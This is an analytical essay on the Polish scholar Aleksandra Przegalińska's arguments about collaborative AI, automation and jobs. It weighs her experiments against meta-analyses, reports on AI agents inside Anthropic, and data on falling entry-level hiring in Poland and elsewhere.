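# Aleksandra Przegalińska on AI, automation and the future of work

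## Who Przegalińska is and what she said about automation before ChatGPT

Aleksandra Przegalińska (born 1982) is a Polish philosopher and management scholar who studies how people work with artificial intelligence. She is vice-rector for innovation and AI at Kozminski University, a private business school in Warsaw, and a fellow of the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (CLJE) at Harvard Law School. She also has a radio programme about technology in Poland and appears regularly on a television commentary show there. Her central claim is that companies should build and introduce AI to work with people, not to replace them. She held a version of this view well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and put generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) into mass use. Her earlier forecasts are a baseline for judging how far she later changed her mind.

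### From virtual beings to management

Przegalińska came to the subject through philosophy. In 2014 she received a doctorate from the University of Warsaw for a thesis on the phenomenology of virtual beings, which were chatbots and avatars, the figures that represent people in games and online worlds. Phenomenology is the study of experience as it appears to the person who has it.

She published most of the thesis as a book in 2016, and Sylwia Psica (2017) reviewed it in *Świat pod lupą fenomenologa* for a Polish journal of the philosophy of science. According to Psica, Przegalińska treated her own experience of entering a virtual world as a kind of experiment and also drew on neuroscience research. She examined two early chatbots, ELIZA and A.L.I.C.E., and argued that users approach such programs much as they approach other people, by trying to grasp a personality. She thought programmers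 should allow for how this affects users' thinking. She cared more about how people experience a technology than about how it serves society. Psica praised the book's erudition but found little analysis of AI itself and no clear answer to its subtitle's question of how phenomenology changed artificial intelligence.

This background helps to explain why her later experiments on human–AI collaboration examine workers' feelings as well as their output. None of it is labour economics, however, and her doctorate gives her no special authority on employment figures.

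According to Widok's *Aleksanda Przegalińska*, a biography in a Polish journal of visual culture, Przegalińska chaired a working party on media regulation at the Council of the European Union in 2011 and took part in research on identity in the virtual world Second Life as a Fulbright scholar at The New School in New York. From 2016 she did research at the Center for Collective Intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studies how people and computers can solve problems together.

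By then her formal field had changed to management. In 2020 she completed her habilitation, the Polish qualification above a doctorate, in management at Kozminski. In July 2026 the university announced that the Polish president had awarded her the country's highest academic title, also in management (Kozminski University, *Prof. Aleksandra Przegalińska receives the title of professor of social sciences*, 2026). She also heads HumanRace, the university's research centre on human–machine interaction.

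### The Harvard post

Published biographies differ on when she began at Harvard. Academia's *Zrozumieć człowieka* (2019), an interview in the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, gave 2020 as her planned start. The Daily Economy's *Aleksandra Przegalinska* gave autumn 2021, after a visiting fellowship from March to May of that year at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank. Infoshare's *Aleksandra Przegalińska*, a later conference biography, gives 2022, and the most exact published date is March 2022. The two earlier dates were plans, so 2022 is the most reliable year.

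Przegalińska is a professor at Kozminski and has held research posts at Harvard. She joined Harvard Law School's Labor and Worklife Program, where she was a Senior Research Associate working on AI, robots and the future of work. According to the center's *About CLJE*, the program grew in 2002 out of a training scheme for trade unionists that Harvard had run since 1942, and was renamed the Center for Labor and Just Economy (CLJE) in 2023. Her fellowship there reportedly began in April 2026. Her profile on the center's website, *Aleksandra Przegalinska*, confirms that she is a fellow but gives no date, and the photo caption still has her old title.

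The center does advocacy as well as research. It describes its purpose as helping "to empower working people", and it develops legal strategies to strengthen unions. Her views are her own, not the center's, though her ties to it are growing closer. Kozminski University reports that her team there and CLJE are preparing a joint bid for a European Research Council grant to study AI, migration and employment.

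### Commercial and advisory roles

Przegalińska also has ties to companies that sell AI skills and software. Her closest tie is to CampusAI, a Polish firm that sells AI training. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, its founder, Aureliusz Górski, gathered a group of scholars that included Przegalińska and her frequent co-author Dariusz Jemielniak. In November 2024, CampusAI (2024) told visitors to a technology fair that they had developed its "Human+AI Collaboration" method together. When it raised $10 million from investors in June of that year, CampusAI (2024) said that its teaching model builds on her work, that she sits on its scientific advisory board, and that she has lent her likeness to one of the avatars that present its lessons. The company did not disclose in either statement whether she is paid or holds shares.

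CampusAI also uses her research in its advertising. On its sales page *The AI revolution is here*, the company offered British customers lifetime membership for £199 and promised a 60% increase in work satisfaction and a 40% improvement in efficiency. It credited both figures to research by Kozminski, Harvard and MIT "led by" Przegalińska but named no study, so customers could not check them. In *This isn't a story about technology. This is our story*, CampusAI says that its own imprint published *Converging Minds*, the book on collaborative AI that she wrote with Tamilla Triantoro, and that the book describes in detail the concept behind its business.

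Her other roles are less closely tied to her thesis. In March 2023 the software company Escola announced on its *Press Office* page that she had joined its supervisory board. A year later the organisers of the Infoshare conference described her as an "expert advising companies on how to use AI for growth". She sits on the council of Łukasiewicz-ITECH, a state research institute, and since February 2026 she has also sat on a council that advises the Polish prime minister.

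A firm that teaches people to work with AI benefits if customers believe they will need to do so in the future, so it makes sense to compare Przegalińska's claims with data from researchers who have no commercial interest in the answer. But the firm's interest is a poor reason to think she adopted the view for its sake, because she was already describing doctors and teachers working with intelligent machines in 2017, more than five years before CampusAI existed.

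### Automation, augmentation and technological unemployment

Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means a machine helps a person do a task better or faster. Both terms apply to tasks, and most jobs contain many tasks.

In one morning, a family doctor might fill in the same referral form a dozen times, search blood results for signs of a rare disease, explain a diagnosis to a frightened patient and decide on a treatment. A program that completes the forms automates that task, while one that marks a suspicious blood result for her to check augments the search. The conversation with the patient may stay the same. The doctor still has a job, but with a different mix of work.

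Technological unemployment is job loss caused by machines taking over work faster than new work appears. It concerns the whole labour market, so nobody can infer it from the tasks in a single job. Suppose a clinic employs ten doctors who each spend a fifth of the week on forms. Software that takes over the forms frees as many hours as two full-time doctors work. The clinic may use those hours to see more patients, or it may dismiss two doctors. Dismissals add to technological unemployment only if new work doesn't appear quickly enough to replace what machines have taken. Augmentation can lead to the same choice, since doctors who read blood results twice as fast need half the hours for them. The effect on employment depends on how much more medical care people want and can pay for, and on what the employer decides.

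### The 2017 interview

In November 2017, while doing research at MIT, Przegalińska set out her early view of automation and the future of work in an interview, *Nowe technologie* (the full title translates as "New technologies: what instead of work?"). The interviewer, Marcin Wandałowski, edited a newsletter for the Civic Congress, a Polish forum for public debate.

He began by asking whether machines enrich only the owners of capital. She said it depends where one holds the magnifying glass. She saw an enormous concentration of capital in very few hands, and a technological lead that rivals could hardly close. In her view, no start-up could achieve alone what Google could, however gifted its engineers. It could seek a corporation's backing or settle for smaller ambitions. But she also pointed to the mobile phone, which the same kind of global company had made cheap enough for people on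 very low incomes. She therefore thought technology could be democratic as well as oligarchic. The example answers only part of his question, because it shows that poor people gain as users of technology but not who receives the income when a machine takes over paid work.

Przegalińska said that technological unemployment had been familiar since the nineteenth century and that technology had created jobs as well as removing them. She gave the examples of user-experience designers and social media specialists, occupations nobody had heard of ten or fifteen years earlier. But the new jobs usually go to a different social group from the one that lost the old ones, and she called the resentment of those who lost out understandable. A country can therefore end a decade with as many jobs as it had at the start and still have a large group of people whom the change has made worse off.

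She also doubted that the balance would hold. She said it remained an open question whether technology would reach a tipping point after which it creates far fewer occupations than it takes away, and that people "have the right to worry about it". Her examples cannot settle that question, because they show that new occupations arise but not how many people those occupations employ.

She expected automation to reach jobs sooner if a programmer could easily reduce them to explicit rules. Routine activities would very probably disappear from human work altogether, and jobs that resist such rules would be automated last. From this she inferred that women would be much better placed than men in the short run. Women had traditionally done the caring and teaching, where human work would be safe for a long time, while men had more often done routine work, for instance in factories. This inference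 depends on which work counts as routine. Office work also involves a lot of routine, and many of the people who do it are women. Two years later, Przegalińska herself told Academia that AI could take over filling in the same forms again and again.

She thought more complex work would not disappear soon but would gain what she called a technological component. Doctors would work with computer systems that estimate a patient's risk of disease, and teachers would use augmented reality, which lays digital images over the view of a real room. The nature of these jobs would change somewhat, but people would still be needed. She was describing augmentation without using the term, and this was an early form of her later case for collaborative AI. She gave no figures for any of these forecasts and only loose time spans, such as "a short horizon" and "for a long time yet", so it is hard to say exactly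 what would have proved her wrong.

Wandałowski then raised the possibility of a world without work, some decades away. Przegalińska asked whether that was a threat or perhaps a hope. She said people everywhere treat work as what gives life meaning, yet most don't have their dream job and sometimes wish machines would do their work for them. She suggested that passion, learning and discovery might take the place of work. When he objected that this was techno-optimism, she agreed, and said people without jobs might just as well feel low, drink and play computer games all day. She said nobody would know even roughly how people behave with little or no work until someone tested it with control groups.

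She was also unsure where work ends and leisure begins. She supposed that when she, as a scholar, argued with strangers on Facebook, she was doing a form of unpaid work. She expected work and occupation to become more separate, and training once for a lifelong profession to lose its point. She thought the fixed nine-to-five day might disappear, and that people's income might come from something other than what they now call professional work. She did not say what that source would be or who would pay. The hopeful version of a world without work depends on this more than on anything else she mentioned, because people freed from dull jobs by machines can take up a passion only if they can still pay the rent.

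By 2019 she sounded more certain. She told Academia that automation was a bit like a tall tale and would come far more slowly than eager analysts supposed. She had just watched robots play football in Berlin and found it a pitiful spectacle. She said machines were good at sifting financial or diagnostic data but bad at hanging wallpaper. She expected jobs that consist of one movement, such as shifting fish along a conveyor belt, to disappear, but said most occupations require several kinds of intelligence, social as well as computational. She thought talk of AI replacing them entirely was an exaggeration and that the people who predicted it did not know what they were talking about.

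A machine that can do only twelve of a job's twenty tasks cannot take over the whole job, so the argument is sound as far as it goes. But the example of the ten doctors in the clinic shows why it is less reassuring than she took it to be. An employer who can automate part of everyone's work may need fewer people to do the rest, so many jobs can disappear even if every occupation survives. In 2017 she had left room for that outcome with her tipping point. In 2019 she dismissed as a great exaggeration the idea that AI would march through the world and leave people defenceless and unemployed. She saw the real dangers in deliberate misuse, such as election manipulation, hacking and autonomous weapons.

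## Her case for AI that works with people, and the experiments behind it

In 2017 Przegalińska expected doctors and teachers to gain new tools and keep their jobs. After generative AI became widely used, she argued that companies should design it for that outcome. She calls such systems collaborative AI. They are designed to work through a task with a person, for instance by asking questions, instead of delivering a finished answer.

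She made the case most concisely in an interview with Straight Arrow News, *AI is coming for 300 million jobs. Is the future work optional?* The article is undated, but its writer calls a July 2023 McKinsey forecast recent, so she probably spoke in the second half of that year.

### The argument

Her reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People and AI are good at different things.
2. AI has no experience of its own and bears no responsibility, so a person has to direct it.
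3. When people and AI work together, both output and job satisfaction rise.
4. Firms that choose full automation will therefore be disappointed.

In the interview she said collaborative AI "does not do the job instead of you". Kozminski and Harvard were testing a tool of this kind on salespeople and marketers, and she said both productivity and job satisfaction had gone up. She hoped AI would take over routines and leave people with work that is interesting and fun. She thought full automation could go wrong in many ways, because the technology has no experiences or emotions and gives poor results to people who just rely on it. She said firms that chose full automation "will probably not be very happy with their choice". She wanted people to look carefully at the pace of automation and find the proper use cases for it. She also said generative AI could not do some kinds of work and should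 not do others.

AI's lack of inner experience is a weak reason to think it needs human direction. A thermostat has no inner life either, and it runs without supervision. How much supervision a system needs depends on how often it goes wrong, how serious its mistakes are and whether anyone would notice them. Responsibility is a better reason to keep a person involved, since somebody has to answer for a wrong diagnosis. But a person can answer for work without sharing in it, as a factory director does.

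The conclusion that full automation will disappoint also requires a comparison with AI working alone, which the third premise does not provide. Suppose a copywriter's advertisements score 50 out of 100 when she works alone and 70 when she works with AI, while AI alone scores 80. Working with AI has improved her advertisements, but her employer would get better ones from AI alone. Even if AI alone scored only 65, the employer might accept the lower quality because AI costs so much less. Neither of Przegalińska's two experiments had a group that could show how well AI does alone.

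### Preferences and interviews

In *Cobots in knowledge work* (2021), published before generative AI was in mass use, Sowa, Przegalinska and Ciechanowski studied how people might share managerial tasks with AI. They applied the word "cobot", short for "collaborative robot", to office software such as virtual assistants. They distinguished several levels of human–AI proximity, or how closely a person and an AI system work on a task, ranging from separate work to constant exchange.

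The team first surveyed 366 people about their preferences for working with different types of AI. It then used scenarios and interviews with six participants to explore how people could collaborate with virtual assistants. The team concluded that the results generally confirmed its hypothesis that collaboration raises productivity, and called them proof that the future of AI in knowledge work lies in close collaboration between people and machines rather than full automation.

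"Proof" is far too strong a word for this evidence. A survey of preferences shows what people would like, and they have an obvious reason to prefer a future in which they keep their jobs. Six interviews can reveal ways of working that a researcher had not thought of, but they cannot measure productivity. The study's idea of proximity is more useful, because an experimenter can vary how closely people and AI work together and measure the result.

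### An assistant built to ask questions

Przegalińska's next study did measure performance. She ran the experiment with the Harvard economist Richard Freeman, Tamilla Triantoro and others, and they reported it in an October 2023 manuscript, *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration*. The journal version, *Collaborative AI in the workplace* (Przegalinska, Triantoro and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same two theories in its title.

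The team built its assistant on GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT would usually produce a full text from even a vague request. The researchers used fixed instructions and a few worked examples to make their assistant give shorter replies and ask follow-up questions, unless the user's request was already detailed. They hoped this would make users think critically and reach the solution together with the assistant.

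The researchers recruited 94 students and professionals at a Polish business school. Many were managers taking executive courses, and only 6% worked in or studied marketing. They randomly assigned 43 participants to use the assistant and 51 to work alone. Each had up to 45 minutes to plan a marketing campaign for a new chewing gum, and three marketing experts scored the plans from 1 to 5.

The team divided the campaign into four parts to apply task-technology fit, the theory that a tool improves performance only where its abilities match the task's demands. The team classed each part as routine or creative and as simple or complex. The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 large.

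| Task | Type | With assistant | Alone | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of a typical customer | Routine, simple | 3.10 | 2.09 | 1.13 |
| Analysis of competitors | Routine, complex | 3.33 | 2.06 | 1.39 |
| Written advertisement | Creative, simple | 3.17 | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Product name | Creative, complex | 3.51 | 2.80 | 1.07 |

Across all four tasks, the average was 3.27 with the assistant and 2.25 without it. These gains are very large, but they provide little evidence about task-technology fit. Under that theory, a chatbot should help a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others, and this one helped a great deal with all four. The gain was smallest for product names, though the manuscript includes no test of whether the gains really differed between tasks.

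The other theory, the resource-based view of the firm, holds that companies gain a lasting advantage from resources that are valuable, scarce and hard to copy or replace. The team argues in the manuscript that AI fits these criteria well, but GPT-3.5 seems a poor fit because any competitor could rent it from OpenAI. Skill in using AI is a better candidate. The team found that people who said they had used generative AI a lot did better than people who had never used it, averaging 3.31 against 1.99 on the analysis of competitors, for example. But there were only 13 people in the experienced group and 12 in the inexperienced one, and the comparison mixed people who had the assistant with people who did not. Experienced users may also have differed in other ways, so the gap does not show that training would produce the same benefit.

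The manuscript's abstract also includes the claim that humans outperform AI in creative tasks. The experiment could not test this because no group consisted of AI alone. The claim rests on two indirect findings. Experience with AI made no significant difference to product names, and in the conversations the team analysed, people used a more varied vocabulary than the chatbot. Yet people with the assistant came up with better names than those without it.

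It is also unclear how much participants collaborated with the assistant. They finished in 19.5 minutes on average, less than half the time allowed. One sample answer from the assistant group describes the perfect customer for "your new chewing gum". A chatbot would address its user this way, so the participant probably pasted in its reply. The sample answer from someone who worked alone is in imperfect English. We can't tell from one pair of answers how common copying was, but if many participants did it, the judges were largely comparing GPT-3.5's writing with that of business students, and the assistant's questions may have added nothing. The team could have tested whether the questions helped by giving some participants ordinary ChatGPT. The judges agreed only moderately, averaging 0.464 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

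The evidence for the rise in job satisfaction is even weaker. The researchers asked participants whether they felt satisfied, pleased or frustrated during the tasks, but the manuscript contains no results for these questions. It also doesn't contain either of the satisfaction and efficiency figures that CampusAI advertised. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on product development, provides better evidence, since professionals who used AI reported more positive emotions. But enjoying an exercise is different from being satisfied with a job, which also depends on pay, security and what happens after the novelty wears off.

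### When close collaboration backfires

In *When working closely with AI backfires*, Przegalińska later challenged the assumption that closer collaboration with AI is always better. The article summarizes a 2026 experiment she ran with Jesús Mascareño, Burkhard Wörtler and Leon Ciechanowski. They recruited 221 employees in Germany and the Netherlands from fields such as technology and consulting. Each participant developed business ideas with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then picked the best one and wrote a plan for carrying it out.

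The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's behaviour. In the high-proximity group, it acted as an equal partner, opening the conversation, offering ideas unprompted and encouraging the person to contribute equally. In the low-proximity group, it replied only when the person addressed it and left them in charge. Trained raters who took no part in the sessions then scored the choices and plans.

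People who worked closely with the chatbot chose worse ideas, averaging 2.76 out of 5 compared with 3.24 in the other group. The gap almost disappeared when the ideas to choose from were highly original. Close collaboration also led to worse plans, but the effect was much smaller among people who used a lot of the chatbot's wording in their plans.

Przegalińska's explanation is that constant exchange breaks up attention. A person who has to follow suggestions, reply to them and judge ideas all at once finds it harder to step back and choose. This is plausible, but her summary includes no direct measure of attention, and the equal partner differed from the low-proximity chatbot in several ways. Participants might, for instance, have found it harder to reject an idea from a partner than from a tool.

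She also concluded that people do better when they actively draw on AI's suggestions than when they collaborate with it only superficially. However, the team measured reliance by how much of the chatbot's language ended up in the plan, and wholesale copying would raise that measure too. People who relied heavily on the chatbot wrote better plans regardless of how closely they had worked with it. Perhaps GPT-4o wrote better plans than most participants, in which case an employer might get the best result by letting it write the whole plan.

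The experiment undercuts the 2021 conclusion that people and AI should work closely together, at least when the job is to choose among ideas. It also casts doubt on the question-asking assistant, which, like the equal partner, took some of the initiative in the conversation. Przegalińska now advises companies to decide at each stage how closely AI should be involved, and to use it as a consultant when people have to evaluate options. *The Cybernetic Teammate* is consistent with this advice, since it found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, while human judgment remained valuable in choosing among them. Everyone in Przegalińska's experiment had a chatbot, so the results can help a company choose between two forms of collaboration, but not between collaboration and automation.

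### When a pair beats its stronger member

Other researchers have made the missing comparison between people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured all three. They did the work at the MIT centre where Przegalińska had been a researcher.

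The pairs of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, on a scale much like Cohen's d, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. On average, then, an organisation that cared only about the measured result should have used the stronger one alone.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than AI, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when AI was better, the pair did worse than AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review gives an idea of why. AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, while the pair reached 69%. With pictures of birds, AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair reached 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust or overrule the AI.

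The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose from a fixed set of options. When they created something, such as a text or image, they gained 0.19 over the better partner, though there were too few data to rule out zero. This fits Przegalińska's results fairly well. Her marketing tasks mostly involved creating things, and her later experiment found that close collaboration did harm when people had to choose.

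Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. As of October 2026 they had covered 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers measure how AI performs alone, and the team checked its agents' work on small samples. Still, the results show the same pattern as those for older AI systems. The first half of Przegalińska's third premise is therefore well supported, since people produce better work with AI than without it. These averages don't support her conclusion about full automation.

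She can reasonably reply that most of these experiments test a poor form of collaboration. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 review, AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons, though the studies may have differed in other ways. Participants also seldom had the chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and finds tentative evidence that pairs did better when participants found out whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people had this feedback and with losses when they did not. Employees who use a system every day may get better at knowing when to trust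 it, which a single laboratory session would not show.

A company may also care about more than average accuracy. In medicine, one rare mistake can outweigh a hundred small gains, so a doctor who catches it may be worth keeping even if she slightly lowers average accuracy.

### From chatbots to agents

The marketing experiment tested a chatbot that answered one message at a time, on a chewing-gum campaign that took people twenty minutes. That makes it a poor guide to the much longer tasks that companies now also give to agents, AI systems that work with little or no help. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the best model from the AI company Anthropic in March 2024 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that the company's later model Claude Mythos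 Preview could work for at least 16 hours.

Anthropic's own research offers a more current test. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), the company estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of it from general instructions while a person only supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Collaboration was therefore still the most common arrangement, at about two thirds of the work, but Claude-led work was catching up fast. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Claude models rated how automated each task was, and Anthropic sells Claude.

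METR separately assessed Anthropic between August and October. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to AI. Globaia's summary of the findings attributes the speedup mainly to AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. This is close to Przegalińska's picture of AI making people more productive. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning.

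Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. This supports Przegalińska's view that people and AI bring different strengths, but the boundary between them is moving. The Next Web describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

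Agents also make it impractical to work through each task in constant dialogue with AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Przegalińska's later advice to keep AI at a distance therefore suits agents better than her question-asking assistant does.

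Her prediction that firms would be disappointed by full automation still held in at least one workplace late in 2026. The research institute Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest available. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it sets for employees, so Epoch would have been disappointed if it had handed those tasks over entirely. But the models failed on the quality of their work, and later models may do better without having any of the experiences or emotions she said AI lacks.

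## Job loss: how her forecast changed and where others disagree

In a February 2024 interview for The ExCo Group, a leadership consultancy, Przegalińska told Anastassia Lauterbach (2024) that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had "outperformed my wildest expectations". Five years earlier, she had said predictions that AI would replace whole occupations were exaggerated. After ChatGPT came out, she accepted that AI could take over more kinds of work, but she still expected people to have jobs and became more doubtful about a future without work.

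### What changed after ChatGPT

In 2017 Przegalińska wondered whether a world without work might be something to hope for. In 2023 she told Straight Arrow News about a "luxury version of a utopia" in which people work only when they feel like it and live on a very generous universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, employed or not. She said this was "probably not something that's going to happen", so people should push for a future in which they keep working with AI's help.

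The two statements are compatible, since a person can hope for something and think it unlikely. But in 2017 she had left open where people without jobs would get their income, and by 2023 she doubted the most obvious answer, a basic income. Her doubt is a good reason to want people to keep their jobs, but not to expect that they will, because machines could take over the work even if no government pays a basic income.

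She also seems to have changed her mind about the pace of automation. In 2019 she told the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences that automation was a bit like a tall tale. In 2023 the same magazine published *Człowiek a autonomiczne technologie*, which she wrote with Modliński under the surname Przegalińska-Skierkowska. According to its introductory line, robots will replace people in burdensome jobs "in the coming years". An editor may have written that line, so it is weaker evidence of her view than the interviews.

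Her early forecast was that jobs that resist explicit rules would be automated last, but generative AI reached some of them early. A June 2025 podcast summary by TechGuide lists advertising, marketing and design among the fields generative AI is disrupting. The summary is in the host's words but draws partly on her research. It includes a forecast that using AI will be the default within five years and a warning that people who rely on it too much get generic results.

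At a technology conference in Warsaw, she said that real art would survive, according to Science in Poland's *Przegalińska*. She thought people might come to treat human-made things as premium products and pay more for them. That could protect some artists' incomes, but premium markets are usually small. If a company pays extra for a human illustrator on its annual report and uses AI for the other fifty pictures it needs that year, illustration survives as an occupation but with much less work.

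In June 2026 she told the Polish news site naTemat, in *Bezpieczny zawód dla młodych w erze AI?*, that it is a mistake to choose a career purely out of fear of AI, and that people should consider what the work means in their daily lives. She said people who are interested in physical work such as metalwork or joinery should do it. So she did not recommend the trades as protection from AI, although in 2019 she had used hanging wallpaper as an example of what machines do badly. The advice makes sense for someone starting a forty-year career, because nobody can say which jobs will be safe for that long. It is less useful to a school-leaver who has to earn a living in the next two or three years.

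### Do beginners gain or lose?

Lauterbach learned her trade at the consultancy McKinsey by analysing numbers and collecting data to compare companies. She asked Przegalińska how people would learn if AI could do such work instead of junior staff. Przegalińska replied that AI would teach and supervise juniors, allowing them to "grow quickly". She expected firms to define juniors by their psychological maturity and no longer by what they can do. She also said organisations "will consciously let people learn, even if technology can take over completely".

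Her optimism depends on that last prediction. An AI tutor can help only beginners who have a job to learn in, and a firm that can automate beginners' tasks has less reason to hire them.

Suppose a junior analyst costs a firm €60,000 a year and produces work worth €50,000. She needs three years to become fully useful, so the firm loses €30,000 training her. Then AI learns to do the same work for €5,000 a year. Her work is now worth only €5,000 to the firm, which loses €55,000 a year while she learns. Even if an AI tutor cuts her training to one year, it costs the firm €25,000 more than before. The firm may also worry that a rival will hire her as soon as she is useful. Przegalińska could be right that juniors learn three times as fast, and firms could still hire fewer of them.

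AI could instead make the analyst cheaper to train by letting her do more valuable work from the start. With AI's help, she might produce work worth €45,000 that AI could not do alone. Her year of training would then cost €15,000, half of what it cost before.

Izabela Grabowska, a professor at Przegalińska's own university, is more worried. In Rzeczpospolita's *Za chwilę nie będzie gdzie zdobyć doświadczenia* (2026), an interview published in December, she said AI was already changing the Polish labour market, though not necessarily through dismissals. Firms can recruit less, leave posts empty when people go, or expect more from those who stay. The newspaper calls the danger a "wave of non-hiring" in its headline and warns in its introduction that young people may find it harder to get their first work experience.

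Grabowska also warned that employers may cut jobs in occupations that survive, a point Przegalińska had missed in 2019, but Grabowska does not predict mass unemployment. Grabowska's international project, Link4Skills, simulated the Polish labour market up to 2060. Under present conditions, Poland would then have about 1.24 million unfilled jobs and about 924,000 people who were unemployed or working below their qualifications. With faster progress in AI and automation, the number of unfilled jobs would fall to about 301,000, but the number of people in that position would rise to 1.3 million. AI would therefore ease the ageing country's shortage of workers but leave more people without suitable work. Because the simulation covers more than thirty years, its results depend heavily on its assumptions, and they can't show what is happening to beginners now.

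Bukengolts, in *AI, Early-Career Jobs, and the Return to Thinking*, reports on a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used data from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed fields had fallen by up to 16% since late 2022. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks rather than augment them. This supports Przegalińska's broader case that it matters how companies use AI. It also suggests that many employers were not letting people learn once the technology could do their work.

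Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a very different result in Denmark. They linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours by 2024. That is strong evidence against a general collapse in these occupations. But an average across all ages can hide losses among beginners, and the data end before capable agents came into wide use. A commentary from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, *The work AI can't do but I can*, also reports no meaningful job losses from AI so far. Its writer describes cuts in entry-level hiring as "my reality" but accepts that they do not yet show up at scale in the data.

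Polish figures point to weaker hiring, though most of them come from the technology sector. According to Poland Insight (2026), large technology companies in Poland hired 25% fewer recent graduates in 2024 than in the year before. Brandsit's *IT jobs for beginners*, a trade press article, reports that junior posts made up under 5% of Polish IT job offers in 2025 and 2026. It attributes the low share to the end of low interest rates and the spread of remote work as well as AI. Interest rates rose at nearly the same time as ChatGPT was released, so the fall in offers alone cannot show how much AI contributed.

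TVP Info's *AI odbiera pracę polskim programistom* reports that Polish IT companies' revenues were rising again without a matching rise in job offers, which is one reason to suspect that a lack of money doesn't fully explain the fall in hiring. AI could explain it, but so could cheaper workers abroad. IT employees surveyed by the recruitment firm ManpowerGroup feared those workers more than AI, and only 23% mentioned a risk that AI and other new technologies would replace them. However, the survey is poor evidence about hiring because it asked people who already had jobs.

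The best evidence for Przegalińska's side is less direct. Brandsit argues that AI is now helping "AI-native" juniors overcome technical barriers and take on important roles in project teams. Such juniors would resemble the analyst whose work gains value from the start. But an article about juniors who were hired can't show whether they make up for those who weren't. Brandsit's *IT jobs*, using American data, concludes that companies are recruiting far fewer juniors but dismissing few of those they already employ.

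The problem is also spreading beyond programming. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-level Jobs* (2026) describes disruption to entry-level jobs in consulting and finance, the kind of work Lauterbach had asked about. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work* (2026) reports that more than one in three young workers worldwide are in occupations with medium to high exposure to AI. Exposure means that AI could change many of the tasks in a job, so the figure is not an estimate of how many young people will lose work.

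On hiring, Grabowska's warning fits this evidence better than Przegalińska's prediction. The claim that AI helps juniors learn quickly may still be true, since hiring figures don't measure how fast people learn once they have a job.

### When anyone can do expert work

Przegalińska called AI "the great equalizer" in the same 2024 interview. Before 2023, she said, people who wanted to work with AI had to master programming languages, data science and machine learning. Now "everyone can prompt and get an output", whatever their education. In Science in Poland's *Przegalińska*, from about mid-2025, she said users no longer faced any barriers related to their competence.

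Almost anyone can get an answer from a chatbot, but getting a good one is harder. TechGuide's summary calls writing instructions for AI a "power skill" and says that what sets people apart is how they use tools everyone has. Both claims imply that people with equal access still get unequal results. naTemat's *Połowa Polaków nie nadąża za AI* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,000 Polish adults in which half said they sometimes or very often could not keep up with the development of AI. The survey's sponsor, ClickMeeting, sells a platform for online training, so it benefits if people feel they need training.

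Another objection applies even if AI does make everyone's work equally good. In February 2026 the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson distinguished tools that level expertise from tools that create new tasks. A levelling tool lets people with little training do what only experts could do before. This helps newcomers enter the field, but it also makes the experts' knowledge less scarce, and employers and clients pay experts partly for that scarcity.

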